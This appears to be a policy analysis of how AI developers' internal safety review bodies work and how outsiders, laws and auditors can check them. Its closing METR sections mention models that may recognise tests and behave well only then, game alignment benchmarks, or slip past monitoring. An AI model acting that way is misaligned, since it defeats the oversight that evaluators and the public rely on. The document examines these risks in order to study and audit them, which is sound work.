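The team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studying how chatbots affect people psychologically. According to *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, Blueprint for Free Speech's summary of the Journal's report, some members feared losing access to the Gemini developers' work and, with it, the ability to ask the right research questions. Some asked to transfer to research teams that were staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. DIGITIMES also reports internal concern that the team would become worse at spotting cybersecurity threats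 in new models.

Google replied that many of its teams work on AI safety and that bringing the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The move has an advantage in terms of the three lines, because reviewers who leave DeepMind no longer work for the people who build Gemini. But they now belong to a division whose job includes persuading governments that Google's products are safe, which may give them a different conflict of interest, and they will be further from the evidence.

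In 2024 Google made the opposite argument when it moved responsible AI teams from its research division into DeepMind. Google's *Building for our AI future* explained that the teams would "be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Google's 2026 statement does not explain why closeness to the models now matters less than closeness to other responsibility teams.

Google had put AI reviewers in global affairs before. *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* reports that Responsible Innovation, the team that checked projects against the AI principles, was in the division's compliance office until Google began restructuring the team in early 2024. The team was there in 2023 when its head edited the risk assessment of Bard, so distance from the product teams evidently did not keep the reviewers out of that dispute.

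Google has not published the arrangements that will determine whether the 2026 move does damage. If the 90 people can still run their own tests on unreleased models and send the results straight to the Launch Review forum, the move may hardly matter. But the staff were right to worry if this group must ask DeepMind for access and report bad results through a head of lobbying.

### OpenAI's Preparedness team

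The Financial Times reported that OpenAI broke up its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, a few weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, though this is disputed. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) and other accounts of the Financial Times report describe the change as part of a wider restructuring. Constantin adds that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public and that nobody appeared to have lost a job.

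OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but biological and cyber risks now have separate leaders. A biologist who works beside the people training a model may find problems sooner than a central team would. But the biology and cyber leads may start to use different standards of evidence without noticing, or they may both miss a risk that spans their areas. Suppose a model is only moderately good at biology but very good at breaking into laboratory computers. Each lead could reasonably report that the model is below the threshold, and only someone who read both reports together would notice the combined risk.

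The change was also one of several to OpenAI's safety teams. The company dissolved its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams in 2024, and *OpenAI just dissolved the team responsible for AGI mission safety* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that it disbanded its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, testified during Elon Musk's lawsuit that other teams had taken over some of the earlier research. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* gives his list of the company's safety groups, which still included Preparedness as a separate team. The headcount of about 200 is a poor measure of review staffing, because it includes people who train models to behave well and people who write the rules for them.

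OpenAI's next decisions count against the most pessimistic interpretation. Within two months of the reported change, it had put Astra in its highest cyber risk category and refused to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Someone was still producing unwelcome evidence, and executives were still acting on it. But neither decision depended on biology, so they are a weak test of how the divided work fits together.

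### Google's 2019 council and Axon's ethics board

Outside members can solve part of the independence problem because they don't rely on the company for a salary or promotion. Two well-known attempts to use outside members ended badly, for different reasons.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members were to discuss how the company applied its AI principles. They included a philosopher, a behavioural economist and a former American diplomat. Google planned four meetings that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her statements on transgender people and immigrants. Others objected to a member who ran a drone company. One member, Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google ended the council on 4 April, before it had met.

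The dispute was about the council's membership, but the council would probably have been weak anyway. Four meetings a year is very little for a company of Google's size, and Google had not said that the council could see particular projects or that anyone had to respond to its advice. Google also chose all the members, without a public process that might have revealed the objections earlier. Once the dispute began, Google had no agreed way to replace a member, so it could only put up with the protest or close the council.

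Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a much more substantial board in 2018. In 2019 its members publicly recommended against putting face recognition on body cameras. Axon agreed not to sell the feature at that time, which was a real concession for a company whose main customers are police forces.

The arrangement broke down over drones armed with Tasers. Axon asked the board about a small trial in which police would use them, and after about a year of discussion the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later, in May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far more ambitious plan than the trial the board had rejected. The board objected publicly. Axon paused the project on 5 June, and the next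 day nine board members announced their resignations.

The project stopped, at least for a while, and the public objections very likely contributed, so the resignations don't prove that the board failed, as is sometimes claimed. Axon could have overruled an internal committee without anyone outside the company knowing. But members can resign only once. Axon then set up a new advisory council, and the Associated Press reported in December 2025 that police in Edmonton, Canada, were testing Axon body cameras with face recognition, about six years after the old board advised against it.

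Companies can make outside members harder to ignore or dismiss by publishing the members' terms, letting them release their own advice, and agreeing in advance to wait, say, 30 days before going against it. Delaware's conditions prevent OpenAI from dropping its Safety and Security Committee in a week, as Google did with its council.

### Protecting people who object

Resigning can cost employees more than it costs outside advisers. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later disclosed Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India, had refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released former employees from the agreements.

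The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Reviewers are often in this position, because releasing a model against a committee's advice may be reckless but legal.

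California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, closes part of this gap. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, a group that should include many members of a frontier review team. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the developer has broken no law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally, update the person who reported each month on the company's response, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. If a report accuses an officer or director, the company must not share it with that person.

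The protection is narrow because the Act sets its threshold for catastrophic risk at much the same scale as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. An analyst worried about the hospital software would have to rely on other laws. An engineer who noticed a dangerous ability by chance might have to as well, since assessing such risks was not part of the job.

Companies can fill these gaps in their own rules. Anthropic's 2025 policy let staff report possible breaches anonymously, and the company promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. A developer could also require the board's consent before anyone dismisses, demotes or transfers a reviewer who has filed a written objection in the past year. The rule should cover transfers because a manager can usually remove a difficult reviewer without firing them, by moving them to another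 team during a reorganisation.

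## What an outsider can check from published documents

Most outsiders who judge a review committee never see a case file or talk to a whistleblower, so they have to rely on what the company publishes. A statement such as "our council reviews projects against our principles" could describe a council that reviewed four projects last year and approved them all, or one that reviewed 400 and refused 50.

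### One claim, part by part

An outsider can split such a statement into smaller claims and check what supports each one. The table breaks down Google DeepMind's claim that its Responsibility and Safety Council (RSC) evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles. "Confirmed" means published documents give specifics, such as names, rules or a particular case. "Asserted" means the company says so but gives outsiders no way to test it. "Undisclosed" means no public answer is known.

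| Part of the claim | Status | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The council exists | Confirmed | DeepMind has described it since 2023, and two documents cover its review of AlphaFold 3 |
| Members | Partly confirmed | DeepMind's web page listed two co-chairs in March 2026; the company has reorganised since |
| Written remit | Asserted | A short description on a web page, with no known public charter |
| Number of cases | Undisclosed | Google's published totals are for AI Principles reviews, not for this council |
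| Share refused or changed | Undisclosed | The council gave "further feedback" on AlphaFold 3, but what changed is unknown |
| Overrides | Undisclosed | None |
| Follow-up | Undisclosed | Google monitors how people use AlphaFold 3, but has not said whether the team acted on the council's feedback |

The AlphaFold 3 review is the best evidence that the RSC does real work. DeepMind's 2024 biosecurity paper named the RSC as the reviewer. Google's February 2025 progress report credited the same review to "a council of senior internal experts in AI responsibility and safety". The two accounts agree, but both come from the same company.

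An outsider can be fairly sure that DeepMind's council exists and has reviewed at least one important project, but cannot tell whether it has ever stopped one. DeepMind may have good reasons to keep individual cases private, since they could reveal unreleased products, but a competitor would probably learn little from the number of refusals in a year.

### The same test for OpenAI and Microsoft

| Part of the claim | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Microsoft's Sensitive Uses program |
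|---|---|---|
| It exists | Confirmed by published rules and system cards | Confirmed by published criteria and named cases |
| Members | Appointment rules published, but no list of members | No list of members; Microsoft has named the executives who oversee the programme |
| Written remit | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Number of cases | Undisclosed | Asserted: more than 450 in the year to June 2026 |
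| Share refused or changed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed, apart from single cases such as the police cameras |
| Overrides | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Follow-up | Asserted: OpenAI has rules for reassessing safeguards | Undisclosed |

Of the three companies, OpenAI has published the most detailed rules and Microsoft the best numbers. Microsoft's total is only "asserted" because nobody outside can count the cases, but it is still useful. If it fell by half next year while Microsoft released more AI products, outsiders would have good reason to ask why.

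None of the three has published the number of times a company overrode its committee's advice. That number would best show how much the advice counts, and a company that keeps proper records should be able to produce it easily.

### How Google's disclosure has changed

In its 2022 progress report, Google said that its central team had conducted hundreds of ethics reviews that year, and it described individual cases over several pages, including its decision not to release Imagen. In its February 2026 report, Google listed the forums that review its launches but did not say how many cases they had handled or what they had refused. The pattern in the surrounding years is more complicated than the steady decline in disclosure that these two reports suggest on their own.

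| Published | Number of reviews | Decisions described |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | More than 100 in six months | Changes to research on visual speech recognition |
| 2021 | None in the account of governance | Refusals on credit scoring and face recognition; a condition on language models |
| 2022 | "Hundreds" | Imagen withheld; a translation dataset published with a data card |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Photorealistic pictures of people allowed, with safeguards |
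| May 2024 | None | None |
| February 2025 | None in the account of governance | AlphaFold 3, reviewed by an unnamed council |
| February 2026 | None in the list of forums | Gemini 3 judged safe to deploy, without naming the group that decided |

VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews* reports the first total of completed reviews, which Google gave in an update six months after its principles appeared.

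Google was most open about refusals in 2021. Its *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* describes one decision at Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies. In 2019, a Cloud committee considered products that would assess people's creditworthiness. It concluded that, with the technology and data of the time, such a product could treat people differently by gender or race and conflict with the principle against unfair bias. The committee reconsidered the question in mid-2020 and reached the same conclusion.

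A second Cloud committee reviewed custom projects for individual customers. Its four senior executives all had to agree, and they turned down many credit scoring proposals. Cloud then paused all custom work of this kind until it could reduce the risks.

This is much better evidence than anything public about the RSC. It identifies the committee, the principle, the decision and what happened next. It also shows reviewers turning away paying customers.

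The same report describes the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of senior executives that handled the hardest cases. In 2018 it backed Google Cloud's proposal not to offer general-purpose face recognition, and it later approved a tightly restricted tool for recognising celebrities. In 2021 it allowed research on large language models to continue "cautiously", but ruled that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review.

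Outsiders can test the 2021 rule against a later launch, which is a reason to keep old progress reports. In 2023 the head of the review team said her reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to launch Bard, because it was an experiment. That is hard to reconcile with the rule, unless Google had changed it or thought a review could be "full" without a recommendation.

### What Google's totals mean

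Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023) gives the last known total, more than 500 reviews, after the company "more than doubled" the number that year. If the 2023 total was 550, the 2022 total was below 275, so "hundreds" probably meant between 200 and 275.

Google also said in 2023 that it reviewed all its generative AI projects, so the increase may reflect rapid growth in those projects more than a stricter approach to the rest of its work.

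Google's undated blog post *An update on our work in responsible innovation* mentions "thousands" of AI Principles reviews since 2019, which is hard to reconcile with the annual figures. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and the post dates from 2023 or earlier, Google must have done about 1,200 reviews from 2019 through 2021, or around 400 a year. That is well above the likely total for 2022. Google may have counted consultations or reviews by individual divisions in one figure and left them out of the other. Without a definition of a "review", the totals give only a rough idea of scale.

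The closest thing to an approval rate is also in the 2022 report, where Google wrote that "the majority of reviews are approved for launch if the reviewers' suggestions are applied". This sentence is in a paragraph about fairness consultations, so it may not cover every AI Principles review. Even if it does, a majority of 250 reviews could be 130 or 240, and outsiders don't know how many teams applied the suggestions. Google also lists the possible results of a review as approval, approval with recommendations, or "more holistic rework". The list does not include refusal, although Google had described refusals a year earlier.

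The 2023 report follows up on one of the 2022 cases. Google had previously blocked photorealistic people in its image generators. In 2023 its reviewers weighed the danger of deepfakes and misinformation against the benefits for small businesses and creators who wanted high-quality pictures, and agreed to release the technology with safety filters after strict testing. Readers can see that the rule changed and why, but the report does not include the test results behind the change.

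### Why the totals stopped

The change came in 2024, when Google's *End-to-end responsibility* gave no total number of reviews and no review cases. The paper describes how Google develops AI responsibly, so part of the change is one of format. Google was also already merging AI reviews into its general system for managing business risks in 2023, and it restructured the central review team early in 2024. Reviews are harder to count when they are part of a larger launch process.

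Google has continued to publish figures for work other than reviews. Its one-page summary of "responsible AI outcomes" from February 2025 listed more than 300 research papers, $120 million for AI education and 19,000 security professionals who had taken a self-assessment, but gave no number of reviews. Google also reported that its team for finding harmful content had run more than 150 red-teaming exercises, in which testers try to make a product misbehave. According to Google, the same team completed more than 350 in 2025 alone.

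Those exercises are useful for showing how hard Google looked for problems, but outsiders would need to see review decisions to know what it did about them. Google now publishes more evidence about its models than it did in 2022, for example in its separate report on Gemini 3, but less about the people who approve them. This pattern has held for three publications in a row, so it looks like a lasting change since 2024 rather than a decline that began in 2018.

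### The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares the documents of several companies, a task few outsiders have time for. The institute, which campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the Summer 2026 edition in July.

The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and sorted it under 37 indicators in six subject areas. They relied mostly on public documents but also sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each only in areas within their expertise, and the institute averaged their grades for each area.

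| Company | Governance and accountability | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | No |
| Z.ai | F | D- | Yes |
| xAI | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

Three of the four indicators behind the governance grade concern whistleblowing, and the fourth is the company's legal structure. Anthropic's B is therefore little evidence of how it reviews a model. Evidence about review bodies is mostly under "risk governance", one of the four indicators behind the grade for safety frameworks, which is the best starting point for a reader interested in committees.

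The Future of Life Institute says of Google DeepMind that "it remains unclear which internal body can halt deployment independently of executive leadership." The institute recommends clear decision-making authority, an executive risk officer and an independent audit.

DeepMind's Launch Review forum can presumably withhold approval, but DeepMind has not disclosed who its members are. If they are the executives who run DeepMind, the forum can stop a launch only when those executives want to.

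For OpenAI, the institute recommends removing "leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group", which would give the group a veto. The recommendation is clear and easy to check, but it would do little by itself while OpenAI's leadership still chose the group's members. It would work better if the board appointed them.

### The evidence behind the grades

The Future of Life Institute also published the evidence sheets it gave its experts. These are more useful than the grades to anyone studying committees, partly because they cover recent versions of the companies' rules.

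Anthropic's sheet describes version 3.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from April 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approve the company's risk reports, then promptly share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the board and the trust must now both approve a report as well if an important reason for going ahead is that Anthropic adds little to the risk that competitors already create.

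That is a sensible place for a veto, because managers under commercial pressure will be attracted to the argument that their rivals are doing it anyway. Anthropic has also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months that review its past decisions, including decisions to use a model internally. If it does this well, outsiders will get some of the follow-up missing from the RSC's record.

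Meta replaced its framework in April 2026. A Director of Alignment and Risk now has a formal role, and Meta promises a report with each frontier release explaining why the company considered the remaining risk acceptable. The institute notes that the framework does not specify what power Meta's board has over a release. The institute found no oversight body in xAI's framework.

Google DeepMind's sheet shows how the choice of documents can affect a grade. Under advisory roles, the institute records no specific committee with expertise in risk. That fairly describes the Frontier Safety Framework, but DeepMind describes the RSC on its website. An expert who read only this entry might conclude that DeepMind had no such group.

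The OpenAI sheet seems to contain a mistake. It says the board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse management's decisions, but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives that power to the board as a whole. The committee can separately halt releases under OpenAI's agreement with Delaware, so the mistake may not have affected the grade. But anyone quoting the index on a point like this should check the company's document first.

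### What the company survey adds

Nearly half of the questions in the Future of Life Institute's survey were about whistleblowing, and the answers made a large difference to scores. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it gave the institute details of its internal one, which scored 5.6 out of 10. Anthropic and OpenAI publish their policies and scored 5.7 and 5.4. A company that keeps its policy private can therefore score about as well as those that publish theirs if it answers the survey's questions.

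None of the nine companies earned any points for measuring how well its whistleblowing system works, for example by tracking the number of reports, their outcomes and any retaliation. The institute points out that Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish whistleblowing statistics every year. AI developers could publish similar annual statistics on whistleblowing and on their review committees.

In one answer, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". No other company explained how its outside tests related to internal deployment, so OpenAI's disclosure drew criticism that the others avoided. The institute recommends that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before that use begins. OpenAI appears to accept the point, since its November 2026 policy requires a safety review before internal deployment.

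The survey also records how companies were organised in the spring. OpenAI listed Preparedness among its safety teams and projects. A few months later, the Financial Times reported that the company had broken up the Preparedness team. OpenAI's answer cannot show what happened in July, but outsiders can compare it with the company's next answer.

### How much weight the grades can bear

The Future of Life Institute's grades are better evidence about companies' disclosure than about the quality of their review. The institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little, and it has to assume that companies' official statements are true. A developer with an excellent committee would get a bad grade if it published nothing, and one that ignored its own well-written framework might get a good grade.

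The grades also depend heavily on judgment. The institute set no fixed weights, so one expert could give most weight to a company's legal structure and another to its treatment of whistleblowers. Experts did not have to explain their grades, and the individual grades are confidential. If four experts graded an area and one of them changed a grade from B to C, the average would fall by 0.25, nearly the difference between OpenAI's C and Google DeepMind's C-. Most of the small gaps between companies therefore mean little, though the gap between Anthropic and Mistral is large enough to take seriously.

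The index has a few small errors. For example, OpenAI's overall grade is a C in the main table but a C+ in the text, with the same score of 2.28.

The institute that publishes the index is an advocacy group, and it chose the indicators, collected the evidence and scored the whistleblowing policies itself. Its indicators include whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence development and whether it answered the institute's survey. A company could reasonably do neither and still run a good review committee.

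However, both of those indicators count towards the grade for information sharing, so they should not affect the grades for governance or safety frameworks. Outside experts gave the grades, and the institute says it chose them partly because they had no conflicts of interest. It also published its evidence sheets, which a sceptical reader can use instead of the grades.

The evidence behind the summer grades is now six months old. It predates the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's release of Astra with conditions, its refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra and the reorganisation of DeepMind, so the grades don't cover how the companies handled those events.

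### System cards

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Unlike a framework, it can show that a committee was involved in a particular decision.

According to the Future of Life Institute, the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5 records that the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) reviewed the test evidence and concluded that GPT-5's reasoning version had reached the High threshold, so OpenAI needed safeguards before release. This confirms that the group met, considered a real model and reached a conclusion with consequences. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI mentions a SAG recommendation but doesn't reveal what it was.

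A reader could go through all of OpenAI's system cards and note what each one says about the Safety Advisory Group. This would give a minimum number of cases and show whether OpenAI was becoming more or less open about the group's advice. It would not give a refusal rate, because companies normally publish system cards only for models they release, so models that were held back would usually be missing. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, from a newspaper.

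### Leaks and testimony

Staff disclosures are biased in the opposite direction, because people rarely contact a journalist about a review that went smoothly. But the disclosures reveal what companies leave out. Without them, outsiders might never have learned that Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the joint safety board had approved it, or that the head of Google's review team edited the risk assessment for Bard.

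The leaked claim in the Indian case was specific, and Microsoft eventually confirmed the main facts, so it now has strong support. An outsider can also accept that the Bard assessment was edited, but should remain unsure why. A claim deserves much less confidence if it comes from one anonymous source and no document or second person supports it, especially if the source did not witness the events.

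Testimony in court is usually better evidence, because a witness is under oath and the other side's lawyers can ask questions. The chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee declined to tell a reporter whether the committee had formally requested any delays, but later disclosed in court that it had made two such requests.

A lack of leaks is only weak evidence that reviews are going well. The experts consulted by the Future of Life Institute found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. They were most critical of Meta, for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising the company. At a company with that reputation, a reviewer might well keep quiet after management ignored their objection.

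## What law and outside auditors add

A law can require developers to disclose some information, and an auditor can read files that stay private, so outsiders do not have to rely only on published documents and leaks.

If a developer announces that a committee reviews every powerful model before release, the law could require the developer to have such a procedure, to follow it, or to prove to someone else that it did. Recent rules in California, the European Union and New York mostly require developers to have a procedure and follow it. Their requirements for proof are weaker, which is the main reason to want auditors as well.

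### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also known as SB 53, places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model, or started to, with more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, shows that such a developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, and four of them bear directly on internal review:

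- checking risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company
- using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out these processes
- catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight

The Act does not require a committee. A company could probably comply by writing that its chief executive alone reads the test results and decides. But once a company publishes a rule that a safety group reviews every model, it must follow that rule or change it openly. If the change is material, the company must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

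A company that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the revenue threshold, and far less for Google. The penalty also gives lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague, because vague commitments are harder to break.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer would be taking a serious legal risk if it claimed its committee had backed a release that the committee had objected to, but it would probably be safe if it left the committee out of its announcement.

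The Act requires a large developer to provide summaries as proof. With each new frontier model, the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Neither summary has to include a vote, a dissent or the committee's advice. The law firm Steptoe notes that initial proposals would have made third-party audits compulsory. The final text instead requires a company to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, and the company may report that it used none.

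The Act's whistleblower section lets staff who manage catastrophic risks report either a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act, which includes a breach of the company's own framework. A reviewer who sees management skip a promised review can therefore go to the attorney general without showing that the model is dangerous. If the company punishes the reviewer and the case reaches court, the reviewer must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

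*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose writers include Marta Ziosi, describes California's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report also concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. Until it does, the law depends more on trusting companies than on checking what they claim.

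### The EU code and New York's RAISE Act

The EU's code of practice is more specific about who does what inside a company. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the code is a voluntary way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and Meta refused.

The code's safety and security chapter, in the text of July 2025, divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts. The EU presumes that a signatory has done this properly if it assigns them roughly as follows:

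- **Oversight** belongs to a board committee or another suitable independent body.
- **Ownership** belongs to executives who run the work that creates the risk, such as the head of research.
- **Support and monitoring** belong to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or product development.
- **Assurance** belongs to someone such as the head of internal audit, with outside help where appropriate.

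This rule comes closer to requiring independent review than any of the others here. A company that let its head of product check its launches would lose the presumption, but it could still argue that some other arrangement worked equally well.

A signatory also sends the EU's AI Office its framework and, normally by launch, a report on each model. In the report, the company has to explain why it considers the remaining risks acceptable and how it decided to go ahead, including whether outsiders' advice informed the decision. If an advisory group had objected, an honest report would probably include that, though the chapter does not explicitly mention dissent. The public may see only a summary, or nothing. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on these models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

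OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework includes internal practices "that go beyond current legal requirements". A regulator may be able to enforce only the newer Frontier Governance Framework, so an OpenAI reviewer who wants to rely on a promise should check whether it appears there too.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to California's law. Large developers will have to publish a framework and follow it. They will have 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Penalties will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. The department already examines banks, so it may know which internal records to ask for.

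### Most principles stay voluntary

These rules don't cover most of a review committee's work. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if it is both large enough (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and of a listed kind: expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model carries out with no meaningful human supervision, or a model that evades control. This definition excludes cases like the hospital software.

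SB 53 also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government", and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. So a Google reviewer who objected to a Pentagon contract today could cite little in California's law to support the objection.

The EU code is somewhat broader, since it covers harmful manipulation and directs companies to consider risks to fundamental rights. Other laws deal with discrimination and privacy, and the EU bans a few uses outright. But no regulator checks whether a project is "socially beneficial" or whether its benefits substantially outweigh its risks. A company could comply fully with SB 53 even if its committee never discussed fairness. In most cases, the committee's charter and the board's interest in it will matter more than any of these laws.

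### The White House commitments

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a set of safety commitments with President Trump. The companies call it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, but Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities".

The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking into other systems. They also agreed to outside assessments, and to have an independent board committee review internal progress reports. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way to enforce it.

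The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted the timetable listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

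All of this remains voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Oddly, they are due a month before the standards they could audit against. An auditor might focus in the first year on whether models can break out of their test environments, and never open a committee's files.

The board meeting may be the most useful item for internal review. Microsoft did not sign. OpenAI already has a suitable committee. Google may need to give the job to a group other than its AGI Futures Council, which includes senior managers as well as directors and so would not obviously count as independent.

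| Rule | Duty to have a process | Duty to follow it | Duty to prove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework that describes review and governance | Yes; up to $1 million per violation | Summaries only; no compulsory audit |
| EU code, for signatories | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance | A voluntary promise, backed by fines for breaching the AI Act | Reports to the AI Office, including how the company decided to proceed |
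| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework | Yes; up to $1 million, then $3 million | Mainly the company's own disclosures |
| White House commitments | Set up a safety team, control standards and board review | Voluntary | An external auditor, with no deadline for finishing |

### METR's October review of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates powerful AI models, has already done some of the work that the White House's auditors may do. In its *Risk Report* of August 2026, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developers did not intend.

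The argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", so they could not do much harm unnoticed. Another is that the models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic has failed to find. Others concern safeguards, such as monitoring how staff use the models. Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment.

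*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's view of that section on 20 October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR did not change its conclusions after Anthropic commented on a draft.

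METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic had said. But the reviewers based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training, so the reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. How much a clean test result should reassure a reviewer depends on how likely the test was to find a problem. As a hypothetical example, suppose a reviewer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is badly misaligned. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1% if the tests would catch nine out of ten such models, but only to about 7% if they would catch three out of ten.

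Nobody knows how often tests catch bad behaviour in models. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and a model that recognises a test can behave well just for the test. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) raises the related possibility that models get good alignment scores simply because training taught them to do well on those benchmarks.

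Private examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its argument led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because a detailed account of how a monitor fails could help someone evade it. But the best argument for giving outsiders private access is that if companies withhold such examples for security, the public will tend to see a safeguard's successes and miss its failures.

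METR had only the finished report, so its review tested Anthropic's argument but not the company's decision-making. It could not tell whether someone inside the company had objected to an earlier draft.

### More access and more redaction

Anthropic had announced much wider access five days earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic gave up its veto over what they publish but kept the right to require some redactions.

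On 5 November METR published its first results from a high-access assessment. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

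*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on how much AI was speeding up its research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that the speedup was significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public sentence fairly summarized Anthropic's best guess but left out how close that guess was to two.

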